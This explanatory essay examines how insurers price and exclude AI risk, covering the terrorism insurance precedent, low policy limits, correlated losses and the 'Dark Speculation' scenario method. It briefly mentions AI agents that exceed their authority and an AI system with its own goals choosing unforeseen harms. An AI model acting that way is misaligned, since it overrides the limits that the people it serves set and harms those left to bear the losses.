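Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in commercial property policies at no separate charge. Afterwards, reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) largely stopped covering it, and many insurers began to exclude it. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required insurers to offer the cover and committed the government to pay most of the losses above a deductible, without charging insurers a premium in advance. Britain had set up a similar scheme, Pool Re,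 in 1993, after two IRA bombs in London led reinsurers to withdraw from the market.

Terrorism cover went from free to unavailable within months. The chance of an attack may have risen, but probably by much less than that change would suggest. Insurers had learned how large a single loss could be, and they had less capital left to pay for another. Neither the free cover nor its withdrawal was a good guide to how often terrorists would strike. Later premiums did not reflect the whole risk either, because the government took on most of the largest losses for free.

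### AI cover in late 2026

Like terrorism cover before 2001, much of the insurance for AI sits inside ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude the risk by name. Insurers call this silent cover. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI is silent and largely unpriced. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and wrote its report with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* credits a similar figure to Aon, a commercial insurance broker.

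AIUC also estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion of direct damage. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. A company that sells AI cover gains from a high figure, so its estimate needs independent support.

Insurers are also preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. Some of the wording is very broad. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover over an unproven allegation.

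A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, but few insurers have used it so far. AIG, for instance, says it has no current plans to do so. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), published in December by the British law firm Stewarts, reports that AI exclusions which would affect a company attacked by an AI agent are not yet common in cyber policies. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they impose AI exclusions, it will advise clients to look for cover elsewhere.

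Measures of insurers' retreat from AI risk depend on what counts as an exclusion. CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that matches 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Those 90 include combinations nobody would expect an insurer to cover, such as a patent claim under a policy for employment disputes.

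Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, coding exclusions separately from cases where an insurer has taken no public position. They found that insurers are sorting AI risks by type, with some covering models that become less accurate over time and others covering false statements or deepfakes. They treat their count of covered risks as an upper limit because their codes record what insurers claim in public. Of the insurance problems they studied, they consider only the dependence of many companies on a few models to be genuinely new.

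### Why the limits are small

Policies written specifically for AI have low limits. Munich Re and AIUC each offer up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement.

A power law shows why an insurer would want a low limit. The table gives the average payment for each loss above $10 million, using the same two values of *a*:

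| Most the insurer will pay | Average payment if *a* = 0.7 | Average payment if *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $31 million | $21 million |
| $100 billion | $505 million | $30 million |

An insurer that doesn't know which curve is right can misjudge the average payment by a factor of up to 1.5 if the policy limit is $50 million, and up to 17 if the limit is $100 billion. The low limit therefore lets an insurer set a price without estimating how likely the worst losses are.

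Insurers often base that price on a system's error rate in simulated tests. Under Munich Re's aiSure policy, the insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as an accuracy rate, and the insurer pays if the system falls below it. This works because errors are common enough for tests to measure their rate. If a system makes 200 errors in 10,000 test cases, its error rate is 2 percent, give or take 0.3 percentage points. The insurer then has data on the system itself and only has to assume that it will perform about as well in use as it did in the test.

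Tests are less useful for rare disasters and for models that insurers cannot examine. Anthropic gives only vetted users access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that such restrictions and outdated public benchmarks leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

AI insurance policies also have gaps. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover only a listed model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain. Cover for small businesses is getting broader. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy from the insurer Cowbell, due in January 2027, that covers agents that exceed their authority.

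### What a refusal to insure shows

An insurer may refuse a risk that it considers small if the losses could all happen at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million. The expected payout is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the payout will stay below about $131 million in 999 years out of 1,000. If the companies all use the same AI model and the losses come from its failure, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

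Each company faces the same risk in both cases, but with a shared model the insurer must have access to $10 billion at all times. If investors want 5 percent a year to keep that money available, the yearly cost rises by nearly $500 million, and the premium has to be about six times the expected loss. Many customers won't pay that, so the insurer may stop offering coverage even though it knows the risk exactly.

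Insurers also withdraw when they can't tell low-risk customers from high-risk ones. If half of the companies have a 0.1 percent chance each year of a $1 million loss and the other half have a 2 percent chance, the average expected loss is $10,500 a year. A low-risk company that knows its expected loss is only $1,000 may turn down a policy at the average price. The insurer is then left with the high-risk companies, whose expected loss is $20,000 each, and loses money. In a Geneva Association survey, companies that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered serious incidents tended to be more interested in AI insurance, which is consistent with this problem.

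A lack of cover can also result from low demand. BIS, the bank for central banks, reports an estimate that insurance covers only 1 percent of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. Growth in cyber insurance has stalled even though cover has become cheaper and easier to get. The small amount of insurance is therefore a very poor measure of how dangerous insurers think cyberattacks are.

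Insurers' willingness to cover AI is equally weak evidence that AI is safe. An insurer whose policy has a $50 million limit pays the same for a $50 million loss as for a $50 billion one. It also has no reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. This would give insurers a reason to inspect the companies and would produce more prices for AI risk, though again only for losses up to the coverage limit. CSIS favours a government backstop for the largest AI losses but points out that it would be harder to design than the nuclear one. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, whereas a faulty model might cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator.

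### Dark speculation

If past losses don't include the harms that matter most, someone has to imagine them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a regular procedure for this in *Dark Speculation*. One group writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost. An agency combines these estimates with those for past events, publishes the result and asks for another story.

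They take their model from an exercise that the US Treasury runs under the terrorism insurance law. The Treasury once asked insurers to estimate their losses on property, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. No such attack had ever happened anywhere.

The proposal targets what Carpenter and colleagues, following the writer Nassim Taleb, call the Lucretius problem: people tend to assume that nothing worse can happen than the worst thing they know of. The paper's model gives the yearly loss that an analyst misses by relying on the record:

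missed loss = (1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ*

Here *λ* is how often the imagined catastrophe happens, *ξ* is its average cost, and *π* is the chance that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. For an event that costs $100 billion and happens once in 1,000 years, an analyst with a 20 percent chance of thinking of it misses an average of $80 million a year in losses.

This proves that speculation helps, but only if the underwriters' numbers are about right. The model assumes that their errors about costs average out to zero, and there are no outcomes to check them against. The surveys on extinction give a reason to doubt that assumption, because people who answer in percentages seldom go below 0.1 percent. If underwriters assigned 0.1 percent to each of 100 independent scenarios, the implied chance of at least one happening would be about 10 percent, however far-fetched the scenarios were.

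Carpenter and colleagues consider the danger of exaggerated fears. Their main safeguard is to have underwriters judge stories that other people wrote, so that they have no stake in a story and can give it a probability close to zero. This should reduce the effect of writers' enthusiasm for their own stories, but it wouldn't correct a bias that comes from the answer scale.

The Treasury exercise is also a better precedent for estimating losses than for estimating probabilities, because insurers report what they would lose if the bomb went off, not how likely it is to go off. They can do this because they know which buildings and workers they insure near the blast. For AI, they would need to know which customers depend on which models, but a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market found that insurers collect little information about customers' use of AI. Collecting it would make the loss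 estimates much better, even if the probabilities remained guesses.

A detailed story also makes the probability harder to estimate. The chance that a bomb explodes on that exact corner on a given Tuesday is practically zero, so the underwriter has to treat the story as an example of a wider class, such as all radioactive bombs in large American cities. The underwriter must then decide how wide to make the class, which is the reference class problem again, this time with imagined cases.

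The paper acknowledges other limits. Writers may favour dramatic events or ones that resemble the past. The model treats catastrophes as independent, but real ones may trigger one another. Terrorists could learn from published scenarios, and an AI system with goals of its own might choose a kind of harm that nobody had written down. The total leaves out catastrophes that nobody imagines, so it would be a lower bound on the risk even if the estimates for every story were perfect.

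Some of the benefit doesn't depend on the probabilities. In one of the paper's scenarios, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and needs access to a laboratory to make it. Readers can see that laboratories could control access more tightly, whether the underwriters put the chance of such an attack at one in 100 or one in a million.
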